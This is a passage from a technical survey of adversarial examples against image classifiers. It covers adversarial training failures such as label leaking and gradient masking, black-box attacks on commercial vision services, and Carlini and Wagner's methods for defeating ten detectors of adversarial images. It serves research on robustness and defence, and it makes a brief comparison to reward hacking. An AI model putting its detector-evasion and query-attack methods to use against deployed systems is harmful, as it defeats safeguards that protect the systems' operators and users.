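| Many steps, least likely label | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Many steps, least likely label | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
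| Many steps, any wrong label | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps, any wrong label | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The adversarially trained network did nearly as well against the one-step attack as on clean images. It was almost as vulnerable as the ordinary network to the many-step attack towards the least likely label, and slightly more vulnerable to the untargeted many-step attack.

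Kurakin's group also trained on images from many-step attacks, but this added no robustness. They suspected that the task needed much larger networks. Doubling the number of filters in each layer brought accuracy under one-step attacks close to accuracy on clean images, but none of their networks came close to clean accuracy under many-step attacks. A group at MIT soon made many-step training work on the smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

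They found some consolation in how poorly many-step images transferred between networks. At ε = 16/255, 56% to 58% of the FGSM images that fooled one ordinary Inception v3 also fooled another, compared with 13% to 15% of the images from the many-step attack that targets the least likely label. An attacker without the weights would therefore do best with one-step images, which the adversarially trained network could apparently handle.

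### Label leaking

Kurakin's group had good reason to avoid plain FGSM in training. When they trained and tested with it, the network was more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 86.2% of adversarial images at ε = 2/255 and 88.7% at ε = 8/255.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels depends on that label. The pattern is also simple and predictable, because it comes from a single gradient. A network that sees enough of these patterns in training can learn to recover the label from them. They counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified the adversarial image made using the true label but misclassified the version made without it.

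Kurakin and colleagues also found the effect in the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow's group had trained on FGSM images in 2014. At ε = 0.3 (77/255), they counted 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed the effect earlier because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented.

The remedy was to keep the true label out of the attack. When the attacks in both training and testing used the least likely label instead, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on adversarial ones. For tests with FGSM, the group recommended replacing the true label with the one the network predicts. But a network trained on images made this way classified only 40% to 43% of FGSM images correctly, barely more than an undefended network. Training on random noise did not help either.

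Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, doubted that the true label was the cause. On CIFAR-10 they observed the same effect even when the attack did not use the true label. They found that after adversarial training, the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM copy became slightly negative for changes between about 1/255 and 3/255 (0.004 to 0.012). In that range, moving further in the direction of the original gradient lowers the loss, so a larger attack makes the image easier to classify.

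The two explanations are compatible. Reversed gradients can explain leaking when the attack doesn't use the true label. But on ImageNet, the large accuracy advantage of adversarial images over clean ones disappeared when Kurakin's group changed the label used in the attack, which suggests that the network had also learned to exploit the true label.

### The degenerate minimum

Reversed gradients are a symptom of a wider problem, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, described in May 2017. The defender wants a low loss on the worst image within the budget. One-step training replaces this worst image with $x_{\text{FGSM}}$, the output of the one-step attack, and minimises the loss there. A sufficiently flexible network can achieve this in two very different ways. In the first, no image within the budget has a high loss, and the network is robust:

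$$J(x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x', y) \;\approx\; 0$$

In the second, images with a high loss still exist, but the one-step attack does not find them:

$$J(x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x', y)$$

Tramèr's group called the second solution a degenerate minimum. It is possible because the weights determine both how the network classifies an adversarial image and which image the attack produces.

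Suppose an image has a single pixel, with a value of 0.50, and ε is 0.06. Near 0.50, the loss rises gently as the pixel's value increases, so FGSM moves the pixel to 0.56, where the loss is only 0.1. Below 0.50, the loss dips briefly and then climbs to 5 at 0.44. The training loss includes the 0.1 but not the 5, so nothing pushes the weights to change. Tramèr and colleagues compared this with reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

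To see which solution training had reached, they examined the Inception v3 that Kurakin's group had trained. They measured the loss from a one-step attack as a share of the loss from a many-step attack. The share averaged 19% on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the trained one. The trained network's gradients were also larger, with an average size of 0.17 compared with 0.10. One-step training had left a strong gradient that pointed in a poor direction for an attack, whereas distillation had hidden the gradient by shrinking it to zero.

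Images that the attack computed on the adversarially trained network also fooled other networks less often. An ordinary Inception v4 classified 68.9% of them correctly, compared with 60.8% of the images computed on an ordinary Inception v3. This is hard to explain if the adversarially trained network had merely learned to recognise one-step images, because Inception v4 had no such training.

The reverse experiment weakened the hope that this training would protect against black-box attacks. At ε = 16/256 (0.0625), the trained network correctly classified 73.4% of one-step adversarial images made using its own weights, but only 63.7% of those made using an ordinary Inception v4. The same attack therefore worked better without access to the network's weights than with it, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

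### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature lies close to the original image, an attacker can get past it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr's group spent part of the budget, α, on a step in a random direction and the rest on FGSM:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(n), \qquad x' = \tilde{x} + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde{x}} J(\tilde{x}, y)\big)$$

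Here $n$ is random noise with a separate value for each pixel. In the one-pixel example, a random step to 0.47 would land on the slope that FGSM missed, and the gradient there would lead to 0.44. The attack still needs only one gradient. The table gives accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet test images with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. All the attacks target the least likely label.

| Network | One step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
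|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 30.4% | 20.0% | 13.7% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 73.4% | 35.2% | 41.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 49.3% | 43.7% | 30.1% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 78.6% | 62.5% | 58.4% |

The random step more than halved the accuracy of the adversarially trained Inception v3. A random first step even worked better than a first step along the gradient on that network, but not on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, which is larger. The random step also strengthened attacks on ordinary networks, so part of the misleading curvature exists without adversarial training.

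Training on the new attack did not solve the problem. On MNIST, a network trained this way classified more than 90% of random-step images correctly but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr's group then tried to stop the network from influencing the attack it was trained on. In ensemble adversarial training, some of the adversarial images come from other networks, which the defender has already trained and keeps fixed. Because adversarial examples transfer, these images are still fairly strong attacks on the network in training, and changes to its weights cannot make them weaker.

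For each batch, the program randomly picked either the network in training or one of the fixed networks and used it to make half of the images adversarial. One Inception v3 trained with two fixed networks and another with three. Images from fixed networks take little compute, since the defender can calculate the gradients once in advance, but training took 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for Kurakin's network.

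The group tested the resulting models on adversarial images made using networks that had played no part in training. They ran five attack methods on each of three such networks and on the three combined, and recorded the lowest accuracy over these 20 attacks. The budget was again 16/256.

| Network and training | Clean images | White-box one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
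| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

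The ensemble method raised accuracy under the worst transferred attack by about seven percentage points over one-step training on both architectures. The third fixed network added little, which suggests that separating the attack from the network mattered more than the variety of the images. Gradient masking also decreased. On the two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3, the one-step attack produced 13% and 18% of the loss from a many-step attack, up from 7%. The trained Inception ResNet v2 later served as a baseline in the NIPS 2017 competition.

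The method did not help every network. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on four architectures on MNIST, and for one of them, a fully connected network, adding a single fixed network lowered accuracy under the worst transferred attack from 67.5% to 61.4%.

Tramèr's group reported that white-box random-step and many-step attacks still worked about as well against ensemble training as they had against one-step training. Kannan's group later measured accuracy under the worst of eight targeted white-box attacks, with budgets up to 16/255 and at most ten steps. The ensemble-trained Inception v3 scored 1.3%, compared with 1.5% for Kurakin's network and 0.7% for an undefended one.

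The protection against transferred attacks also depended on which network was used to make the images. Tramèr's group had proved a bound on the error under a future black-box attack, but the bound is useful only if that attack resembles the ones used in training. In CIFAR-10 experiments at ε = 16/255, Na and colleagues had already found that a one-step-trained network correctly classified 55.8% of many-step images made on an ordinary network, but only 28.5% of those made on another one-step-trained network. An attacker who knows the defence can therefore train a substitute network in the same way and make the images on it.

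Kannan and colleagues did something similar on ImageNet. They used a many-step attack to compute adversarial images on a network they had trained against such attacks, and these images reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. Their network also used another defence, logit pairing. Logan Engstrom and colleagues defeated logit pairing later in 2018, but the images computed on that network had still fooled the ensemble-trained one.

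Later work made one-step training competitive with many-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, started each attack from a uniformly random point within the budget and reached 46% accuracy under a 50-step attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 (0.031), roughly the level of earlier many-step training. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), the best one-step method came within half a percentage point of the best many-step method on CIFAR-10 in less than half the training time. Plain FGSM training can still collapse without warning, a failure that Wong's group named catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saw accuracy under a ten-step attack fall from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the training data, while the network remained robust to the one-step attack.

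## Attacks without access to the model's weights

FGSM and its successors need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. Companies that offered image classification over the internet kept their weights secret, so an outsider could only submit images and read the answers. By the end of 2017, researchers had found two ways around this. An attacker could build a similar model and rely on transferability, or could send the target a large number of slightly different images and use its answers in place of the gradient. Attacks still took more work without the weights, particularly when the attacker wanted the model to output a specific label.

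### Training a substitute

Papernot's group had used a substitute network to get around distillation. The general method, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumes that the attacker sees only the target's top label and has no large set of labelled images. The target supplies the labels instead:

1. Collect a few suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record the label it returns for each.
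3. Train a substitute network on these images and labels.
4. Make a new image from each existing one, using the substitute's gradient.
5. Add the new images to the set and repeat from step 2 for several rounds.
6. Attack the substitute with a white-box method and send the results to the target.

If the target gave image $x$ the label $y$, and $F_y$ is the substitute's probability for that label, the new image in step 4 is

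$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_y(x)\big)$$

with λ = 0.1. The new images lie in directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help to locate the target's decision boundaries, where one label gives way to another. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. The set doubles in each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

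The group first tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service. It trained a neural network on MNIST images they uploaded, but did not disclose the network's architecture or weights. They built one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The substitutes had accuracies of only 81.20% and 67.00%, but the MetaMind network misclassified 84.24% and 78.72% of the FGSM images computed on them with ε = 0.3 (77/255).

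They then attacked MNIST models they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. The table shows the share of 10,000 FGSM images (again with ε = 0.3) that each model misclassified.

| Queries to train the substitute | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
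| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, refined method | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The refined method periodically reverses the sign of λ and, after three rounds of doubling, extends only 400 randomly chosen images per round. The attacker uses all the queries to train the substitute, and after 800 of them could compute any number of adversarial images without querying the target again.

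These were easy targets, however. MNIST is a simple task, and Amazon's model was a logistic regression, the kind of linear classifier that FGSM defeats most easily. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) got much weaker results when they ran the substitute attack on a convolutional MNIST network. Their attack started from 150 images and used FGSM with ε = 0.4 (102/255). It fooled the network on 40.6% of images and produced a chosen label in only 7.48% of attempts. They considered the method impractical for a network as large as Inception v3, because the substitute would need similar capacity and an enormous number of labelled images.

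Adversarial training also largely stopped the attack in one of Papernot's experiments. When the target had trained on FGSM images with ε = 0.3, only 1.31% of the substitute's images fooled it at the same ε. When the target had trained with ε = 0.15 (38/255), 38.54% of the substitute's images fooled it at ε = 0.3, compared with 10.12% of images computed directly on the target, so part of the apparent robustness was gradient masking.

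### Making a chosen label transfer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied transfer between five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted adversarial images computed on one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted images also often fooled the second network, but it almost never gave them the label the attacker had chosen, even when the changes to the images were larger.

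Liu's group reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool one more. They therefore attacked four networks at once and used the fifth as the black-box target. If $p^{(i)}_t(x')$ is the probability that network $i$ gives the target label $t$, the attack minimises

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \, p^{(i)}_t(x')\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1, and here each was 1/4. The second term penalises distance from the original image, but the group set λ to zero and controlled the size of the change through the optimiser's step size. The table shows how often the target network gave the chosen label.

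| Target network | Images computed on one other network | Images computed on the four others |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The attack probably worked best on the three ResNets because they share a design. It failed nine times out of ten on GoogLeNet, the most isolated architecture in the results. The changes to the images were also large, with a root-mean-square size of about 30/255 (0.12). At least one pixel in a typical image must therefore have changed by that much, almost twice the usual ImageNet budget of 16/255. Untargeted ensemble attacks needed smaller changes, about 17/255 (0.07), and fooled the fifth network on 94% to 100% of images.

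Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and network they did not know. They did not query the service to prepare the images. Of the targeted images computed on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the true content, and 2% received labels close to the target. For images computed on an ensemble of four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai labelled one photograph of rose hips, altered to be classified as a stupa (a Buddhist monument), "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The group judged the matches by eye because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's.

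Transfer was useful to attackers but unpredictable. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers' account of a contest in which attackers had no access to the defended models, reports that between a few percent and almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the models and the dataset.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular to each other. This does not fit well with the explanation Goodfellow's group had suggested, that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights and so are fooled by the same direction of change. But when Liu and colleagues plotted the region around a photograph where each network gave the correct label, the edges of the five regions lay close together.

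Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that does not require identical gradients. An image usually has many adversarial directions, and two models need to share only some of them. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near an image, and a step of the allowed length along the gradient raises it by five times as much as the attacker needs. A step in another direction then works if it has at least one-fifth of the gradient's effect. How many such directions can exist at right angles to each other? By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of their relative effects add up to at most 1. If each has a relative effect of at least α, their number $k$ satisfies

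$$k\,\alpha^2 \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2}$$

For α = 1/5 the limit is 25, and Tramèr's group proved that an attacker can always construct that many if the image has enough pixels.

On MNIST with an L2 budget of 5, this construction produced an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled one fully connected network, of which 25 also fooled another. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For convolutional networks, the standard type for images, an average of only 15 directions fooled the first network, and about two of these also fooled the second. The budget was generous, since it exceeds the distance between some images of different digits.

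The group also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. Along the adversarial direction, an ordinary MNIST network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the gap between it and a second network's boundary was only 0.32. Adversarial training of the second network increased this gap to 0.63. An attacker who moves the image by 2.3 instead of 1.64 will therefore usually cross both boundaries. This explains why attacks that barely fool the source model transfer poorly and larger changes transfer better.

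Some of the weakness that models share comes from the data. In a task of telling 3s from 7s, Tramèr and colleagues moved each digit by an L2 distance of 4 towards the average image of the other class, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer, though, even between two accurate models that are both easy to fool. The group showed this with an artificial version of the same task, in which they added a signal to two pixels in the centre of each image. The two values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model cannot use this signal, because neither pixel is informative by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and identify the class from the sign of the product. Both models remained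 easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who can query the target directly does not need transfer. Chen and colleagues designed an attack called ZOO (zeroth order optimization) for services that report a probability for every class. To estimate how the attack's loss $f$ changes with pixel value $i$, ZOO raises and lowers that value by a tiny amount $h$ and compares the results:

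$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The loss is Carlini and Wagner's, with the logarithms of the probabilities in place of the logits. This substitution changes little because $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits if the service does not round the probabilities.

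An Inception v3 input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, two per value, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO reduces the number of queries by updating only 128 values at a time. On ImageNet, it also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 × 3 values and enlarges it to the size of the photograph, leaving only 3,072 unknowns. For difficult images, it later switches to finer patterns and concentrates on the regions that have changed most so far.

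ZOO nearly matched the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It succeeded in every untargeted attempt and in 98.9% of targeted attempts on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, and its changes to the images were almost the same size. On ImageNet, it fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 images, but the average L2 change was about three times as large as in the white-box attack. Each attempt could take up to 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries at two per gradient estimate, and about 20 minutes on one graphics card. The only targeted ImageNet attack reported was a hard case, making Inception v3 label a bagel as a "grand piano". It first succeeded after 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries, and the full run took about 260 minutes.

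These times are for a network on the group's own computer. A commercial service could charge for queries or limit them, and would usually accept only ordinary image files. ZOO's $h$ of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness step in such a file, so an attacker would have to change pixels by larger amounts, which would make the gradient estimates less precise.

In December 2017, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* reduced the number of queries needed by testing random changes to the whole image instead of one pixel value at a time. The attack made Google Cloud Vision, which reports scores for only some labels, give an image a chosen label with ε = 0.1 (25.5/255). *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) later estimated that the attack on this one image had taken about 20,000 queries.

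### Attacking with only the top label

A service can block ZOO by hiding its probabilities or adding randomness to them. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the top label. Most attacks start with the original image and change it until the label flips. The Boundary Attack starts with an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original:

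1. Start with random noise that the model does not assign to the original's class. For a targeted attack, start with a real image of the target class.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance from the original unchanged, and check the label.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and check again. Keep the new image only if its label is still wrong.
4. Repeat until even tiny steps towards the original restore the correct label.

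The altered image moves along the decision boundary and gets closer to the original. The attack adjusts the size of its random steps so that about half of them keep the image misclassified. A much lower share would mean that the steps are too long for the boundary to be roughly flat over that distance.

On ResNet-50, the attack found changes about as small as those found by DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it needed about 1.2 million queries per image. The Carlini–Wagner attack used 16,000 forward passes and as many gradients. A practical attack would need fewer than 1.2 million queries, because the search continued until the typical change was less than a tenth of one brightness step. In a targeted example, Brendel's group started with an image of a Dalmatian and gradually changed it towards a photograph of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, but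 the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

Gradient masking does not stop this attack, which never computes a gradient. On MNIST, the typical change per pixel was 0.060 (15/255) for an ordinary network and 0.065 (17/255) for one defended by distillation. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the typical change from 0.0024 (0.6/255) to 0.0036 (0.9/255), which is still far too small to see.

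Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, using only the name of the top match. The Clarifai models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most of the changes were between about 0.03 and 0.1 per pixel (8/255 to 26/255), which left slightly visible noise in some pictures. They showed five successful examples for each model but gave no overall success rate.

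### One pixel, or one pattern for every image

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes an attack that changes a single pixel by any amount. The attack needs the model's class probabilities. It starts with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour. In each of up to 100 rounds, it combines the candidates into 400 new ones and keeps the better of each old and new pair. This can take about 40,000 queries for one target label.

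An early version of the one-pixel attack paper reported success on 70.97% of images, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). A later revision gives 68.36% for a variant of CIFAR-10 in which many images are already blurred, rotated or noisy. On the original CIFAR-10, a more restricted version of the attack succeeded on 22.6% to 35.2% of images, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the success rate against AlexNet was 16.04%. One pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 image and often easy to see, so the attack is more useful as evidence of how sensitive networks are than as a way to alter images without people noticing.

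Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one pattern that would fool a network on most photographs. Their algorithm goes through training images one at a time. When the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, adds it to the pattern, and brings the result back within the budget. With 10,000 training images and a budget of 10/255 (0.039), the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new ImageNet photographs across six networks.

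Computing an adversarial pattern requires a network's weights, but using it on another network requires neither weights nor queries. Patterns computed on one network changed 39% to 74% of labels on the others. But the attacker cannot choose which wrong label each image gets, and most images ended up with one of a few dominant labels. Training a network further on ten such patterns reduced the success rate of a newly computed pattern only from 93.7% to 76.2%.

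### Cheaper queries after 2017

Later attacks needed far fewer queries. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports removing the top three labels from 70% of 50 images on Google Cloud Vision within 5,000 queries per image. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combined the two approaches of 2017. It computed adversarial images on an ensemble of 20 public networks and used the target's outputs to adjust them. With a budget of 12/255 (0.047), this changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91% of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries each. Both tests were untargeted.

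Attacks that use only the top label have improved too. Many use a binary search to measure how far the image must move in each direction before the label changes, then compare the distances. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of this work by testing two directions at the same distance. If only one changes the label, the attacker can tell that it is the better direction without finding the exact boundary.

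## Ten methods for detecting adversarial images

By early 2017, most attempts to make networks label adversarial images correctly had failed, and several groups turned to detection, which looked easier. A detector only has to flag suspicious images so that the system can refuse to classify them. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, suggested that a face-recognition system could then ask a person to check. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, added that an online service could identify and exclude malicious clients, because a detector may catch an attacker's failed attempts before one succeeds.

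Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) also gave a theoretical reason for optimism in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that adversarial images must differ statistically from a network's training images, because otherwise the network would classify them correctly, and concluded that an arms race was not inevitable. But the argument shows only that some difference exists. That difference could be too small to measure in a single image, or it could change whenever the attacker changes method.

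In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner published tests of ten detection methods from seven papers. An attacker who knew the method being used could evade any of the ten.

### The detectors and the attackers

The ten methods fall into four groups:

- Three train a network to recognise adversarial images. Grosse's group added an extra "adversarial" class to the classifier itself. Zhitao Gong and colleagues trained a separate network that examines the image, and Metzen's group trained one that reads the classifier's inner layers.
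- Three use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites each image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training data. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel looked for unusual amounts of the last patterns. Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues discarded those patterns before classifying, and Xin Li and Fuxin Li applied PCA to the network's inner layers.
- Two are statistical tests. Grosse's group compared whole batches of images, while Reuben Feinman and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), measured how close an image is to training images with the same label.
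- Two disturb the network or the image to see whether the label survives. Feinman's group switched off random neurons, and the Lis blurred the image.

Carlini and Wagner tested these methods against three attackers. The unaware attacker does not know a detector exists and runs the Carlini–Wagner attack on the undefended classifier. The fully informed attacker knows everything, including the detector's weights. The partly informed attacker knows how the defender built the detector but lacks its weights and exact training data, so they train a copy on similar images and hope that attacks on the copy also work on the original. All the attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label, and Carlini and Wagner judged each detector by how much it increased the average L2 change the attacker needed.

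### Fooling a classifier and its detector together

Gong's detector is a separate network, so a fully informed attacker has to fool two networks with one image. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single function with eleven classes, the ten digits and "adversarial". Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's logit for digit $i$, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. The combined function is

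$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for each digit } i \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for the adversarial class} \end{cases}$$

When the detector flags an image, the factor $Z_D + 1$ is greater than 1, so the adversarial class gets the largest value (as long as the largest digit logit is positive). When the detector accepts the image, the factor is below 1 and one of the digits wins. An image that $G$ labels "7" therefore fools the classifier and the detector at once. To find one, the attacker runs the usual search on $G$ instead of the classifier's logits:

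$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} G(x')_i - G(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Suppose the attacker wants a handwritten 3 to pass as a 7. Partway through the search, the logits are 9 for "7" and 6 for "3", but the detector's output is 0.5. The adversarial class therefore has a value of 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, which is higher than 9, so the attack has not yet succeeded. Raising the logit for "7" doesn't help, because the value of the adversarial class rises one and a half times as fast. The search has to lower the detector's output instead. Once that output reaches −0.2, the value of the adversarial class is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, which is below the logit for "7", and the attack succeeds.

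Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is close to linear in the logits, so one value of $c$ can work throughout the search.

Gong's detector caught 98% of the unaware attacker's MNIST images, but the combined attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Grosse's network already had an adversarial class, so Carlini and Wagner could attack it directly. The network caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's images and correctly classified about half of the rest, but the fully informed attacker again succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 2.26.

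The partly informed attacker did about as well. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker and the defender separate halves of the training data. Against both ordinary networks and Grosse's defence, 98% of the images transferred. The average change was 5.1 for ordinary networks and 5.3 for the defence. In a later footnote to their paper, Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was vulnerable to attacks based on optimisation, though these took more computation.

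Neither group had claimed that its detector worked on CIFAR-10. There, catching 70% of the unaware attacker's images meant rejecting 40% of ordinary ones.

### A detector inside the network

Metzen's group designed its detector for CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of adversarial images but also flagged 28% of ordinary ones. A fully informed attacker evaded the detector completely, and the average L2 change rose from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still invisible.

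Metzen and colleagues had already considered an attacker who knows about the detector. They adapted the iterative attack so that each step worked towards fooling both the classifier and the detector. With a budget of 1/255 (0.004), this attack cut the classifier's accuracy below 30% and left the detector little better than guessing. They then trained a new detector against this attack, generating new adversarial images as the detector changed, and its accuracy stayed above 70% however the attacker weighted the two goals. Carlini and Wagner describe training their copy of the detector on a fixed set of adversarial images, so their result does not show how well the hardened version would have done. But 70% is modest when guessing gets 50%, and it was measured against a weaker attack than theirs.

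### The border pixels of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the last principal components, which vary little across ordinary images, have unusually large coefficients in adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST, where it was large, and then looked for its cause.

Each MNIST image is a smaller picture of a digit centred on a 28 × 28 grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training set. Ordinary attacks are not restricted to the digit, and they make some border pixels slightly brighter. The detector therefore relied on a peculiarity of MNIST. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images.

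An attacker who knows this can leave the last patterns unchanged. Bhagoji's defence forces every attacker to do so, because its classifier uses only the first $K$ patterns. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers, with $K$ between 9 and 784. Fooling the most robust one, which used 25 patterns, took nearly three times as large a change as fooling the one that used all 784. But these were fully connected networks, and an undefended convolutional network was more accurate and harder to fool than any of them. When Carlini and Wagner combined the method with a convolutional network, it added no robustness. The resulting adversarial images changed only the first patterns, so they also evaded Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector.

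Li and Li's detector passes an image through a series of simple classifiers, one for each inner layer of the network, and rejects it if any of them flags it as adversarial. The first classifier had caught 80% of L-BFGS images with no false alarms. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, it caught 62% and falsely flagged 37% of ordinary images. Because each classifier made errors like these, the full series rejected 92% of ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

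### Statistical tests

Grosse's batch test checks whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. About 50 adversarial inputs had been enough for it to detect FGSM and JSMA. When Carlini and Wagner ran it on 100 MNIST images from their own attack, it found no significant difference. On CIFAR-10, it found none even with 10,000 images.

Feinman's kernel density test works on single images. It takes the output $h(x)$ of the network's last hidden layer and compares it with the outputs for all training images $X_t$ that have the label $t$ the network has just assigned:

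$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

A low value means the image resembles few training images with that label, and the detector flags it. On CIFAR-10, the test failed even when the attacker made no effort to evade it, because 80% of adversarial images had a higher value than their originals.

The test did work on MNIST, so Carlini and Wagner attacked it in two stages. They first found an ordinary adversarial image, then continued the search with an extra penalty:

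$$\max\big(-\log K(x') - m,\; 0\big)$$

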